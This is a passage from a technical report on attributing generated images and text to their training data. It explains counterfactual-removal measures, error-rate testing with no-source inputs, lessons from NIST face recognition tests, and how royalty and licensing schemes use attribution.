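To remove A, we switch off models 1 and 2. Model 3 has seen B and C, and model 4 has seen C and D, so together they have seen everything except A. The same works for any code that sends each picture to the same number of models but never sends two pictures to the same set. If removing A also removed B, every model that saw B would also have seen A. Since both pictures went to the same number of models, they would have gone to the same set, which the code doesn't allow.

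The savings appear with larger training sets. If half of $n$ models train on each item, there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ different codes. With 22 models there are 705,432, more than enough for the 162,770 images in the largest training set, and 33 models would cover a billion items. Generation still takes a lot of computation, because the ensemble has to generate the picture again for every item. That is probably why Dai and Gifford examined only 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble.

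Gifford told MIT that this is the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. "Exact" means that the removed item has no influence on the new generated picture. But removing an item can also change how much the others count. Before we remove A, half of the models are trained on picture C. Afterwards, all of the remaining models are, while B and D are still in half. With half of a real ensemble switched off, such shifts may change the generated picture. An unchanged picture is therefore strong evidence that the removed item wasn't needed, while a changed picture is harder to interpret.

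The method also works only for generators built this way. In an ordinary generator, all the parameters are trained on the whole training set, so nobody can switch off only the ones trained on a particular painting.

### The counterfactual radius

Let $y$ be a generated picture, $y_{-i}$ the picture that the ensemble produces after the removal of unit $i$, and $d$ a measure of how much two pictures differ. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as

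$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i d(y,y_{-i}),$$

the largest change that any single removal can cause. If it is small, the model didn't need any one unit to make the picture.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on training sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, ranging from handwritten digits to celebrity photographs and paintings. In 16 ensembles a unit was a single image, in six it was all the images of one person, and in two it was all the images by one artist. The average radius fell as the training set grew, and this held within each of the three kinds of unit. The decline roughly follows a power law, which is a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. That line accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles ($R^2=0.85$) when $d$ is pixel distance, and 59% when $d$ compares what the pictures show. Dai and Gifford call the decline attribution decay.

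The decline is more striking because the radius is a maximum. A larger training set usually has more units to remove, so there are more chances that one removal will make a big difference, just as a larger index has more chances to produce a high score.

A model trained on 1,336 artworks provides an example of a large radius. It generated a picture whose closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or possibly Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work from the training data changed the picture significantly, whereas removing Thomas Jones's work from the training data of the 50,000-artwork model had left the landscape it generated largely unchanged.

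Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decline. One was that switching off models might have different effects from retraining, so they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. For one set of 256 images and another of 1,024, they trained one model on the whole set and then a separate model for each image, with that image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, and repeating the test with pictures of clothing gave the same result.

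Removing one image takes away a smaller share of a larger training set, which could explain why the radius fell as the set grew. To rule this out, the researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and always removed one group. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell when they fixed the number of times the model saw each image, when text prompts or class labels guided the generator, and when they used two other measures of similarity.

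The retraining check covers only small sets of simple pictures, so the results for larger sets depend on the ensembles. If models trained on different halves of the data draw the same picture, no single item can have been necessary for it. This holds even if switching off half of an ensemble changes little only because its members agree more when they have more data.

Evidence from ordinary generators also supports this. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40% of the training data and retrained from scratch. Starting from the same random noise, the new models produced pictures very similar to those from the old models.

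Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. In 2024 Dai and Gifford extrapolated their trend to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. That extrapolation goes far beyond their data, and there are known exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which large commercial generators produced near-identical copies of training images about once in a million pictures. A tester can't use an average radius to determine whether a particular picture is one of these copies.

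### Pictures that no removal changed

Dai and Gifford also trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white, because a radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when colours vary continuously. Of the 3,731 digits the ensemble generated, 14 stayed identical in every pixel no matter what they removed.

According to the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers divided 59,984 images into 190 random groups and removed one group of about 316 images at a time. The ensemble had 20 members, each trained on only about a tenth of the data, which implies that each group went to two members. Each removal therefore switched off two of the 20 members, compared with about half in the other main ensembles.

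The 14 digits therefore survived the removal of hundreds of images at a time, but each removal took few members out of the ensemble. Because the groups were random, the result also doesn't show what would happen if the researchers removed all the images that looked most like one of these digits.

### The False Attribution Rate

Testers often want to know only whether the item that the tool named affected the output. Dai and Gifford test this for nearest-neighbour search. They generate a picture and identify the unit that contains the most similar training image. They then remove that unit from the model, generate the picture again and repeat the search, with the removed images still in the index. If the search returns the same unit, the new picture's resemblance to that unit can't come from training on it, so they count the original attribution as false.

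The search may also name a different unit for an unrelated reason, such as a slight shift in the picture that brings it closer to another training image. To correct for this, they repeat the test with a randomly chosen unit that the search didn't name. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the attribution stays the same after they remove the named unit, and $p_2$ the probability after they remove the random one.

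Let $A$ be the event that the attribution was correct, and $B$ the event that unrelated effects change it. A correct attribution must change once the named unit is gone, and a false one changes only if $B$ happens. So

$$p_1=P(\text{not }A\text{ and not }B),\qquad p_2=P(\text{not }B).$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent, $p_1=P(\text{not }A)\times p_2$, which gives the False Attribution Rate:

$$\mathrm{FAR}=P(\text{not }A)=\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

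If the ratio comes out above 1, Dai and Gifford set it to 1.

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures (the numbers here are invented). The tool names the same source for 72 of them after the tester removes the named item, and for 90 after the tester removes a random item. The FAR is $0.72/0.90=0.80$. Without dividing by 0.90, the tester would have reported 72%, which is too low because some false attributions changed by accident and looked correct.

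With only 100 pictures, the estimate is imprecise. Dai and Gifford calculate a 97.5% confidence interval for each of the two proportions, then take the smallest and largest ratios the intervals allow. In the example, this gives a range from about 0.64 to 1, so the tool may be wrong anywhere from about two-thirds of the time to nearly always. With 1,024 pictures and the same proportions, the range would be about 0.75 to 0.86.

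Dai and Gifford estimated the FAR from 100 pictures for each of their 24 ensembles and found higher rates for ensembles trained on more data. They also used 1,024 pictures each for two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing. In both series the FAR rose almost steadily with the size of the training set, but at different speeds. Paul Melcher, writing for Kaptur, reads their graph of the rates as rising toward 1.0. He concludes that for models trained on tens of thousands of images, the nearest match is "almost never the actual cause".

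"Almost never necessary on its own" would be more accurate. Suppose the training set holds ten near-copies of a photograph, the model reproduces the photograph, and the tool names the fourth copy. Without that copy, the model can still reproduce the photograph from the other nine. The search names the fourth copy again, and the FAR counts a false attribution, although the output plainly copies that photograph.

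The assumption that $A$ and $B$ are independent may fail too. An output that resembles many training images about equally is more likely to switch from one to another by accident, and its original attribution is probably also more likely to be wrong. In that case the FAR underestimates the true share of false attributions.

The FAR also differs from the false match rate. A nearest-neighbour search with no threshold names a source for every no-source input, so its false match rate is 100% whatever its FAR. A tester who has set a threshold could calculate the FAR for only the matches above it, which would show whether influence is more likely when the score is high.

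### When every copy is dispensable

Dai and Gifford base their definition of attribution on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 paper on causation, which they cite. In its simplest form, the idea is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. A familiar problem case is a firing squad in which ten soldiers hit the prisoner at the same moment, and any one bullet would have been fatal. The prisoner would have died even if one of the soldiers had not fired, so by this definition no single shot caused the death, although the squad clearly killed the prisoner.

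If a model trained on ten near-copies of a photograph needs only one of them to reproduce it, the output won't change until all ten are removed. How much each copy seems to matter then depends on the attribution method.

- A leave-one-out test gives each copy an effect of 0.
- If we instead average over training sets that include each copy with probability one half, a copy matters only when the other nine are all missing. Its average effect is $(1/2)^9$, or 1/512.
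- The Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, adds the copies in random order and credits the one that first makes the reproduction possible. Each copy gets 1/10, and the ten together get full credit.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) notes that leaving one item out of the training set removes only the information unique to that item. Any information it shares with other items remains.

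Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-copies in the training data affect a language model. They took 1,000 questions with answers, and another 100 in five versions each, the original and four with one token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of these 1,500 records. A record's influence on itself is how much lower the model's loss on that record was, on average, when the training data included it.

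| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

When a record had near-copies, removing it alone had about a third as much effect as removing a record without them, yet the model reproduced its answer far more closely. A leave-one-out test can therefore show the smallest effect for the text that a model copies most closely.

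The copies were not completely interchangeable, though. Meeus and colleagues measured each copy's influence at 35% of a unique record's. If one copy had been as good as all five, that figure would have been about 6%, because each copy would have mattered only when the other four were missing, which happens one time in 16.

The last row of the table suggests a way to find hidden copies. In another experiment, with 20,000 small photographs, Meeus and colleagues looked for the image with the lowest ratio among those with above-average influence on themselves. Its influence on itself was 0.6680, and another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two images were near-duplicates. If several items have almost the same influence on an output, the tester should check whether they are versions of one work.

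This is a problem for one of Dai and Gifford's proposals. They suggest that a developer could generate pictures until one has a low enough radius, and that this picture is guaranteed to be unattributable. But the guarantee covers only one unit at a time, so a reproduction of a photograph that appears in the training set ten times, under ten different names, could also pass. This matters if anyone uses the radius as a defence in a copyright dispute.

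Dai and Gifford limit their claim to single units. They say methods for groups, or for approximate attribution, remain possible and useful. Their tests with artists and people also account for some copies, since all the images filed under one artist are removed together. But a reproduction filed under another name, or under none, would stay in the model.

If repeated features cause the decay, as they conjecture, removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute, even though it usually makes models copy less. They did not test this. One test would be to train models on the same collection with and without its near-copies and compare the radii.

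Repetition can take two forms, and the radius is small for both. Ten copies of one photograph have an obvious common source. Among a thousand different sunsets by hundreds of photographers, any one may also be dispensable, but no single photographer is then the source of a generated sunset. A tester can distinguish the two cases by removing the named item along with its near-copies. The tester should also remove a random group of the same size, since losing that much data may change the output regardless of which items are removed.

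| Remove the named item | Remove it and its near-copies | Remove a random group of the same size | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Output changes | No change | The model needed this item |
| No change | Output changes | No change | The model needed the work, but no particular copy of it |
| No change | No change | No change | The match shows resemblance; the model didn't need the work |
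| Either result | Output changes | Output changes as much | The test can't separate this source from general loss of data |

The third row still leaves open that a wider group, such as all the pictures of sunsets, was decisive.

### Removing groups with less retraining

Adding up the influence scores of single items is a poor substitute for removing them as a group, because the sum counts near-duplicates more than once. The method in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* accounts for this overlap. On six combinations of data set and model, it predicted the effects of retraining without whole groups substantially better than earlier influence methods.

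Machine unlearning also avoids retraining from scratch. It trains a finished model further to try to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, use it to remove one group of training data at a time, such as an artistic style. They then measure how much less probable the generated picture becomes, using a standard lower bound on its log-probability. The group whose removal lowers this bound most counts as the main source.

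They checked the method against models retrained without each group. In the first test, each group was one of the ten classes of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, such as all the pictures of cats.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Time for 2,048 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS, an influence method | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Similarity | 66.2% | under a minute |
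| Retraining without each class | the standard of comparison | 208 hours |

The difference in accuracy between unlearning and DAS could easily be due to chance, but unlearning was much faster. For the second test, the researchers used Stable Diffusion with further training on 60 artistic styles and tested 16 of them. Unlearning matched retraining's top style for less than half of the pictures (45.6%), compared with 33.8% for similarity.

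The standard of comparison was also weaker in this second test, because Murata and colleagues left each style out of the further training only. The retrained models kept whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about similar styles. Both tests measure how well a method ranks groups, but not how often it should have named none. Murata and colleagues say that a score near zero suggests little influence. A tester could turn that into a rule for abstaining, but would first have to measure how far scores vary from zero when no group has any influence.

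Serrà and colleagues use unlearning in the opposite direction. They make the model unlearn the generated picture, then check which training images it handles worse afterwards. This takes one round of unlearning per generated picture, however many training images there are. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that those images caused the picture, so they also tested the method by removing the images it listed.

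For each of 20 generated pictures, they listed the top 2% of the training images. They removed all 20 lists at once, retrained from scratch, and generated the pictures again from the same noise. They did this six times and compared the results with removing images at random. Their measure was again the AUROC, here the probability that a picture changes more after targeted removal than after random removal. It averaged 0.897 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.786 for the best earlier method, and 0.757 on a collection of captioned photographs, compared with 0.720 for the best earlier method there.

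These results are good evidence that the lists contain influential images, but much weaker evidence about the image at the top, because 2% of CIFAR-10's training set is 1,000 images. A picture may also have changed because of images that the researchers removed for the other 19 pictures. Serrà and colleagues found that almost no two methods had lists that overlapped by more than 35%, so the sources a user sees depend heavily on the method.

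Researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data at once. A method can pass this test even if removing any one image on its own would leave the output unchanged. Dai and Gifford use this to explain why attribution methods keep improving while single sources seem to disappear.

### The open case of language models

Dai and Gifford experimented only with diffusion models. They expect attribution decay in other kinds of model too if repetition in the data causes it, because the repetition is there whichever model is trained on the data.

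Experiments with deleted text fit this expectation. Liu and colleagues, and separately Bordt and Pawelczyk, removed every exact copy of some memorised passages and retrained their models, which still completed a significant share of the passages. When Liu and colleagues also removed text that overlapped with the passages by as little as five tokens, the share fell to about 1%. The models seem to have depended more on the overlapping texts as a group than on the exact copies, although the stricter filter removed so much data that the loss of data may have contributed to the drop. Neither experiment measured how the effect of a single document changes as the training set grows, which a test of attribution decay would require.

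Such a test would also need a suitable measure of how much the output changes. Removing an image from a diffusion model's training data usually shifts many pixels slightly. A language model that always picks the most probable next token may write exactly the same answer after a removal, even though its probabilities have changed. But if two tokens were almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks and alter the rest of the answer. The radius could then be zero even though the removed source had a real influence, or large even though its influence was trivial.

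Comparing the probability of the original answer before and after the removal would avoid both problems. Meeus and colleagues measured influence in a similar way, using the model's loss, but they needed 1,000 training runs for 1,500 short records.

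## Measuring and reporting how often a tool is wrong

Removing a named source tests one match at a time. Anyone deciding whether to use a tool also needs to know how often it is wrong overall, including on inputs where it should name no source. Most published scores cover only inputs that have a source.

### The five outcomes of an open-set test

Suppose a company sells a tool that searches an image generator's training set, and the company claims it can find copies and near-copies of any picture. A tester gives the tool 400 edited versions of training pictures and 400 new photographs with no copy or near-copy in the training set. The tool names a source whenever its best match scores at least 0.85.

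| Outcome | Does the input have a source? | What the tool does | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right source | Yes | Names it | 320 |
| Wrong source | Yes | Names only other pictures | 40 |
| Missed source | Yes | Abstains | 40 |
| False match | No | Names a picture | 60 |
| Correct abstention | No | Abstains | 340 |

The tool named the right source for 320 of the 400 inputs that have one, so its recall is 80%. The missed source rate is the other 20%, which includes both wrong sources and abstentions because the tool failed to find the real source in either case. The false match rate is 60/400, or 15%. The tool named a source for 420 inputs in total, and 320 of those sources (76%) were right.

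The tool handled 660 of the 800 inputs correctly, an overall accuracy of 82.5%. This figure is less useful because it depends on how many inputs of each kind the tester collected. In a test where 99% of inputs had no source, a tool that always abstained would be 99% accurate.

If a tool shows several pictures at once, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer. A lenient rule accepts any list that includes the real source, so a tool can show nine wrong pictures beside the right one and get full credit. The report should therefore also state how many pictures the tool shows.

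### What Recall@k leaves out

Developers usually compare attribution methods by Recall@k, the share of real sources that appear among the first $k$ results, or by mean average precision, which is higher when the right items rank nearer the top. An input without a source has no right item to rank, so neither score can include it. If the tester removed all 400 new photographs from the example, both scores would stay the same.

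These scores can even be higher for the worse tool. Suppose the company removes the threshold, and the right picture ranks first for 20 of the 40 inputs on which the tool used to abstain. Recall rises from 80% to 85%, so a leaderboard based on recall would record an improvement, even though the false match rate rises from 15% to 100%.

Attribution by Customization, the 2023 benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text to Image Models*, has this limitation. Nobody can list the training images that influenced an ordinary Stable Diffusion picture, so the researchers deliberately created influences they could identify. They trained Stable Diffusion a little further on a single picture of an object, or on a small set of pictures in one style, then used it to generate new pictures of that object or in that style. They made more than 18,000 customised models and over four million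 pictures this way. An attribution method is given one of the generated pictures and has to find the pictures from the extra training among a million random images from LAION.

Random guessing would put a given source in the top ten about once in 100,000 attempts. Existing embeddings achieved a Recall@10 of 19% to 55% for objects and 17% to 23% for styles, and training them on the benchmark usually helped. This is good evidence that embeddings can find a source when one exists. But every query in the benchmark has a source, so it doesn't measure what happens when none exists.

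The researchers also convert similarity scores into percentages of influence, which add up to 100% however poor the best match is. For one generated picture, adjusting the conversion to fit known sources raised the top image's share from 0.0002% to 34%. That adjustment is sensible when a source exists, but the researchers had no inputs without a source to use in making it.

When the researchers applied the method to three ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures, the top images received shares of only about 1.2%, 0.2% and 0.3%. Such low shares can mean that many images match about equally well, not necessarily that no source exists. The researchers note that their full LAION index contains more images of similar subjects, which spreads the shares more evenly.

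A tester could turn the benchmark into an open-set test by running each query again with its added pictures removed from the index. The right answer would then be that none of the remaining images was used in the extra training. Some of them may still have influenced the output, because the researchers acknowledge that Stable Diffusion's original training images also affect it.

Newer benchmarks can have the same gap. FakeWiki, the 2026 collection of invented encyclopedia articles, also uses Recall@10 on questions that all have a source.

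### When few inputs have a source

The figure of 76% holds only if half of all inputs have a source, as in the test. Let $\pi$ be the share of real inputs that have a source, $h$ the share of those for which the tool names the right one, $w$ the share for which it names a wrong one, and $f$ the false match rate. The share of named sources that are right is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi(h+w)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the example, $h=0.80$, $w=0.10$ and $f=0.15$. Suppose customers submit 10,000 pictures and 1% of them have a source. Of those 100 pictures, the tool names the right source for 80 and a wrong source for 10. It also names a source for 15% of the other 9,900, which makes 1,485 false matches. Of the 1,575 sources it names, 80 are right, or about 5%.

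| Inputs that have a source | Named sources that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 76% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 190,000 |

The last row would apply to a generator that made one near-copy of a training picture per million pictures. Running this tool on a random sample of the generator's output would give about 150,000 false matches per million pictures, and probably one real copy.

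People don't submit pictures at random, though. A generated picture that an illustrator uploads because it looks like one of their own is much more likely to be a copy than one chosen at random. The relevant figure is therefore the share of copies among the inputs people submit. A company that scans everything its generator produces needs a different estimate from one that handles complaints.

A tester can sometimes estimate that share from the tool's own records. The tool in the example names a source for 90% of inputs that have one and 15% of inputs that don't. If it names a source for 18% of customers' pictures, then

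$$0.90\,\pi+0.15\,(1-\pi)=0.18,$$

which gives $\pi=4\%$. Unfortunately, this estimate is very sensitive to the false match rate. If the true rate were 12%, the same records would imply that about 8% of pictures have a source, and if it were 18%, they would imply that none do. The method becomes useful only when false matches are rare and the tester has measured their rate precisely.

For half of the named sources to be right when 1% of inputs have a source, the false match rate must be no more than about 0.7%, provided the tool still finds as many real sources. That limit falls below one in a million when one input in a million has a source.

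### How many no-source inputs a test needs

Suppose a tool makes no false matches on 300 no-source inputs. Its actual rate of false matches could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of making no false matches on 300 independent inputs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

If a tool makes no errors on $n$ inputs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is close to $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single error in 300 inputs raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

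The invented test is large enough for a tool this inaccurate. Its 95% intervals are 12% to 19% for the false match rate and 76% to 84% for recall. A much more accurate tool would need a larger test, and most of the extra inputs should have no source. The two groups can differ in size because the tester calculates each rate separately. With 100 inputs that have a source and 3,000 that don't, the tester could estimate recall to within about eight percentage points and detect a false match rate of a fraction of a percent.

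These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. A tool will mostly be right or wrong together on 300 photographs of one harbour taken on one afternoon, so they count for far fewer than 300 independent inputs. Splitting the inputs into groups also leaves fewer in each group, which makes each group's error rate less certain. If a test includes 50 portraits and the tool makes no false matches on them, its false-match rate for portraits could still be nearly 6%.

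### Hits plotted against false matches

A tool's two error rates change with the threshold, so reporting only one pair shows only part of its behaviour. In the invented evaluation, the tester might get these results by changing the threshold.

| Threshold | Right source | Wrong source | False matches | Named sources that are right, if 1% of inputs have a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
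| 0.90 | 68% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| None | 85% | 15% | 100% | 0.9% |

A plot of the rate of correct sources against the rate of false matches is a version of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve stops at 85% because, for the other 15% of inputs that have a source, the tool ranks another picture above the real one. When few inputs have a source, the most useful part of the curve is where the false match rate is lowest. At a threshold of 0.95, the tool misses half of the real sources, but about half of the sources it returns are correct.

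An ordinary axis from 0% to 100% squeezes every false match rate below 1% into the first hundredth of its width. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends logarithmic plots for membership inference.

They illustrate the reason with a simple method that guesses "yes" when a model's loss on an item is low. They tried it on an image classifier, using equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the training set. The method was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of a "yes". With a threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives, it found no training pictures. It was much better at recognising pictures from outside the training set, and was right about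 all of the 1% with the highest loss.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can hide this problem because it averages over all false positive rates, including rates far too high for practical use. In this example, more than half of the area came from false positive rates above 50%. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report how many training items a method finds at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and to show the full curve. The same advice suits attribution tools, where the items to count are the correct sources the tool finds.

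A small test is also least precise at the low end of the curve. In the example, a false match rate of 0.5% means two errors in 400 inputs, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. If 1% of real inputs have a source, the share of named sources that are correct at that threshold could be between 22% and 88%. A tester who wants to recommend the threshold of 0.95 should first try it on several thousand new no-source inputs. They have to be new because a threshold that looks best on one set of inputs probably does so partly by luck.

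### How NIST tests face search

Police and border agencies have the same problem when they search a database for a face. The person in the photograph may not be in the database, but some stored face will always be the most similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has included searches for people who are not in the database in its public tests since 2002, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019).

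For its 2019 results, NIST built a database of police photographs of 12 million people and left out 331,254 others. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for absent people that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. For an attribution tool, the false positive rate corresponds to the false match rate, and the false negative rate to the missed source rate.

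The test covers two uses of the software. In an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, and a human reviewer checks them. NIST states that the software's false positive rate is then 100%, because a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns candidates. The reviewer has to reject all of them, as the software company Neurotechnology notes in *FRVT 1:N Identification*. In automated identification, the software returns only candidates whose scores reach a threshold, so it can return nobody.

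A face recognition algorithm's accuracy at ranking candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy when it must also reject searches for people who aren't in the database. In 2019, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. But when the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for absent people, the best algorithm missed 7.9% of the people who were in the database, and all but two of the leading algorithms shown missed more than 10%. The right person scored low when photographs were old or poor, and twins and lookalikes scored high. Ranking alone doesn't reveal this problem, because the right person can still come first with a low score.

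The difference was even larger for press photographs and amateur snapshots. Eight algorithms failed to rank the right person first in 3% to 9% of searches, but missed that person in 31% to 38% when the threshold limited false positives to one search in 100. An attribution tool that does well on clean crops could fail in the same way on heavily edited copies.

Newer algorithms are much better. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 0.1%. (FRTE is the current name of the face recognition tests, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.) The two sets of figures may not be comparable, because NIST uses several kinds of photographs and database sizes. NIST's largest test still uses 12 million people, according to an August 2026 announcement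 by the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026). The company also said it had cut its errors in a border test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, but that relative figure is hard to use without the original error rate and the corresponding false positive rate.

NEC's system correctly identified people in the database 99.85% of the time, but ID Tech Wire took this figure to apply to people in general. If a border agency uses software with these error rates and one traveller in 1,000 is on its watchlist, about half of the software's alarms will be false.

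In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) lists the conditions under which a face search should always succeed, including that the person is in the database. Some police systems still return a fixed number of candidates regardless of score, so a human reviewer must decide whether any of them is right. Grother's examples of incorrect arrests include those of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks.

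Grother also gives an example of a Clearview AI face search in which the two best candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. With a threshold of 45, the search returns nothing, and the investigator may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads. Anyone testing such a system has to include that step. If investigators always lower the threshold to 42 after an empty result, the false match rate at 42 is the one that matters, even if the official threshold is 45.

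### Database size and the mix of faces

In NIST's 2019 test, the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches of a database of 640,000 people, and in 0.31% of searches of one with 12 million. Making the database almost 19 times as large hardly affected the ranking. A larger database contains more lookalikes, but most of them still score below the right person.

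False positives are much more sensitive to the size of the database. If $r$ is the chance that a comparison between two different people passes the threshold, a search of $N$ people has a false positive rate of about $Nr$ when $Nr$ is small. (Biometrics researchers call $r$ the false match rate, but this report uses that term for a rate per input.) Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software for which $r$ is one in a million. The false positive rate is one in 2,000, so 10,000 innocent visitors a day will set off about five false alarms. With the same threshold and a database of 12 million people, a search would return 12 wrong people on average.

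NIST calculated that, to keep the false positive rate at 0.25% in its test, an algorithm could wrongly accept only about one comparison in 10 billion. As a database grows, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold. Grother adds that the false positive rate of some algorithms stays roughly constant as the database grows, so a tester should measure the effect of size rather than assume the formula holds.

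The rate also depends on who is in the database and whom the agency searches for. In another of Grother's examples, one group makes up 20,000 of the people in a database and another makes up 80,000. Wrong matches occur once in 100,000 comparisons within the smaller group and once in 10 million within the larger. After 1,000 searches from each group for people who aren't in the database, the smaller group has 200 false positives and the larger has 8. The average rate is 10.4%, but the rate is 20% for the smaller group and 0.8% for the larger. In one case he shows with real software, a single threshold produced false positives for about 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men.

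Label errors matter more as tools improve. When NIST removed known clerical errors, side views and pictures that weren't faces, one algorithm's miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of its apparent misses came from bad test data. Some apparent false positives were correct matches, because the same person was in the records under two identities. A tester with only two false matches should check whether those inputs really lack a source and report the rate before and after any correction, as NIST does for misses.

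### A one-page reporting template

A report should give the counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can recalculate the results for their own mix of inputs. It should also list near negatives (no-source inputs with close relatives in the index) separately from far ones. In the example below, the overall false match rate is 15% only because the test contains equal numbers of the two. If nine in ten real no-source inputs were near negatives, the rate would be about 25%.

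The template covers a claim of presence, and all its entries are invented. A report on a claim of influence should add the False Attribution Rate, which Dai and Gifford estimate by removing the named source.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The training set contains this picture or a near-copy of it. The test does not cover influence |
| Tool and model | Picture search, version 3; image generator, version 2; tested on 5 October 2026 |
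| Index | The generator's full training set, 200 million pictures |
| Inputs with a source | 400 training pictures chosen at random, then cropped, resized or recoloured |
| Negatives | 400 photographs taken after the generator's release, 200 far and 200 near. A separate duplicate search and a human check found no copies |
| What the tool shows | One picture, or "no source found" |
| Threshold | 0.85, the company's default, fixed before the test |
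| Results with a source | 320 right, 40 wrong, 40 abstentions |
| Results without a source | 60 false matches, 340 correct abstentions |
| Missed source rate | 20% (95% interval: 16% to 24%) |
| False match rate | 15% (12% to 19%) |
| False match rate by group | Far negatives: 6 of 200, or 3% (1% to 6%). Near negatives: 54 of 200, or 27% (21% to 34%) |
| Result at a stricter threshold | At 0.95, the tool names the right source for 50% of inputs that have one, with a false match rate of 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) |
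| Expected share of inputs with a source | 1%, from a manual check of past customer uploads; plausible range 0.1% to 10% |
| Named sources likely to be right | 5% at the default threshold; 0.5% to 36% across that range |
| Label corrections | None after the test |
| Remaining doubts | Customers may submit more heavily edited copies. The test must be repeated if the index grows |

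## Acting on a match in royalties, copyright disputes and audits

The acceptable error rate depends on how the match will be used. Naming the wrong source may misdirect a fraction of a cent in a royalty scheme, but in a copyright dispute it may lead to a lawsuit against somebody who copied nothing. Different uses also rely on different claims, so a tool that passes a test for one use may be useless for another.

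### How attribution services divide the money

A scheme to pay people for what their work contributed to an output needs a claim that the work influenced it. If the pool of money is fixed, the most costly error is naming a wrong source, because that payment comes out of someone else's share.

The Israeli company Bria sells image generators that it trains on licensed pictures. According to Bria's *Attribution Technology*, the company compares each generated picture with its training images by features such as composition, style and texture. Bria says this comparison shows which training images influenced the output, and that creators are paid for "actual usage". The method is a similarity search, so Bria infers influence from resemblance, as Stable Attribution did.

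Bria shares the revenue among works whose relevance score exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number of works. The threshold makes it possible that no work qualifies, but Bria doesn't explain who gets the money then, how it chose the threshold, or how often an irrelevant work passes it. Customers can't easily find out either. Those who run a Bria model on their own computers send each output to an attribution service, but Bria calculates the attribution afterwards and doesn't return it to them.

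Under Bria's own rule, growth of the catalogue can dilute creators' earnings, although its *Licensed training catalog* also promises that it won't. If Bria licenses another thousand pictures of sunsets, more works will pass the threshold whenever somebody generates a sunset. Either more people share the money, or the new pictures displace some of the old ones from the limited number of places.

Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* distinguishes companies that promise to track influence on each output, such as Musical AI and Sureel, from companies that pay contributors according to their share of the training data, such as LANDR. Paying by share requires only an accurate list of the data. Sureel's *Attribution on percentage-level accuracy*, an undated version of the company's website, promises a percentage for all creators in the training data and guarantees that each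 artist's influence "is recognized and compensated properly". A tool that always divides percentages among all the creators cannot report that none of them influenced an output.

The Swedish collecting society STIM is more cautious. Under its licence for AI companies, training fees are split equally among all the works in the licence, and only fees for generated music depend on attribution. Where attribution is unreliable, STIM can reject it but still pays out those fees, based on how the AI service used the works in training. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and requires monthly analyses from licensees to evaluate the technology.

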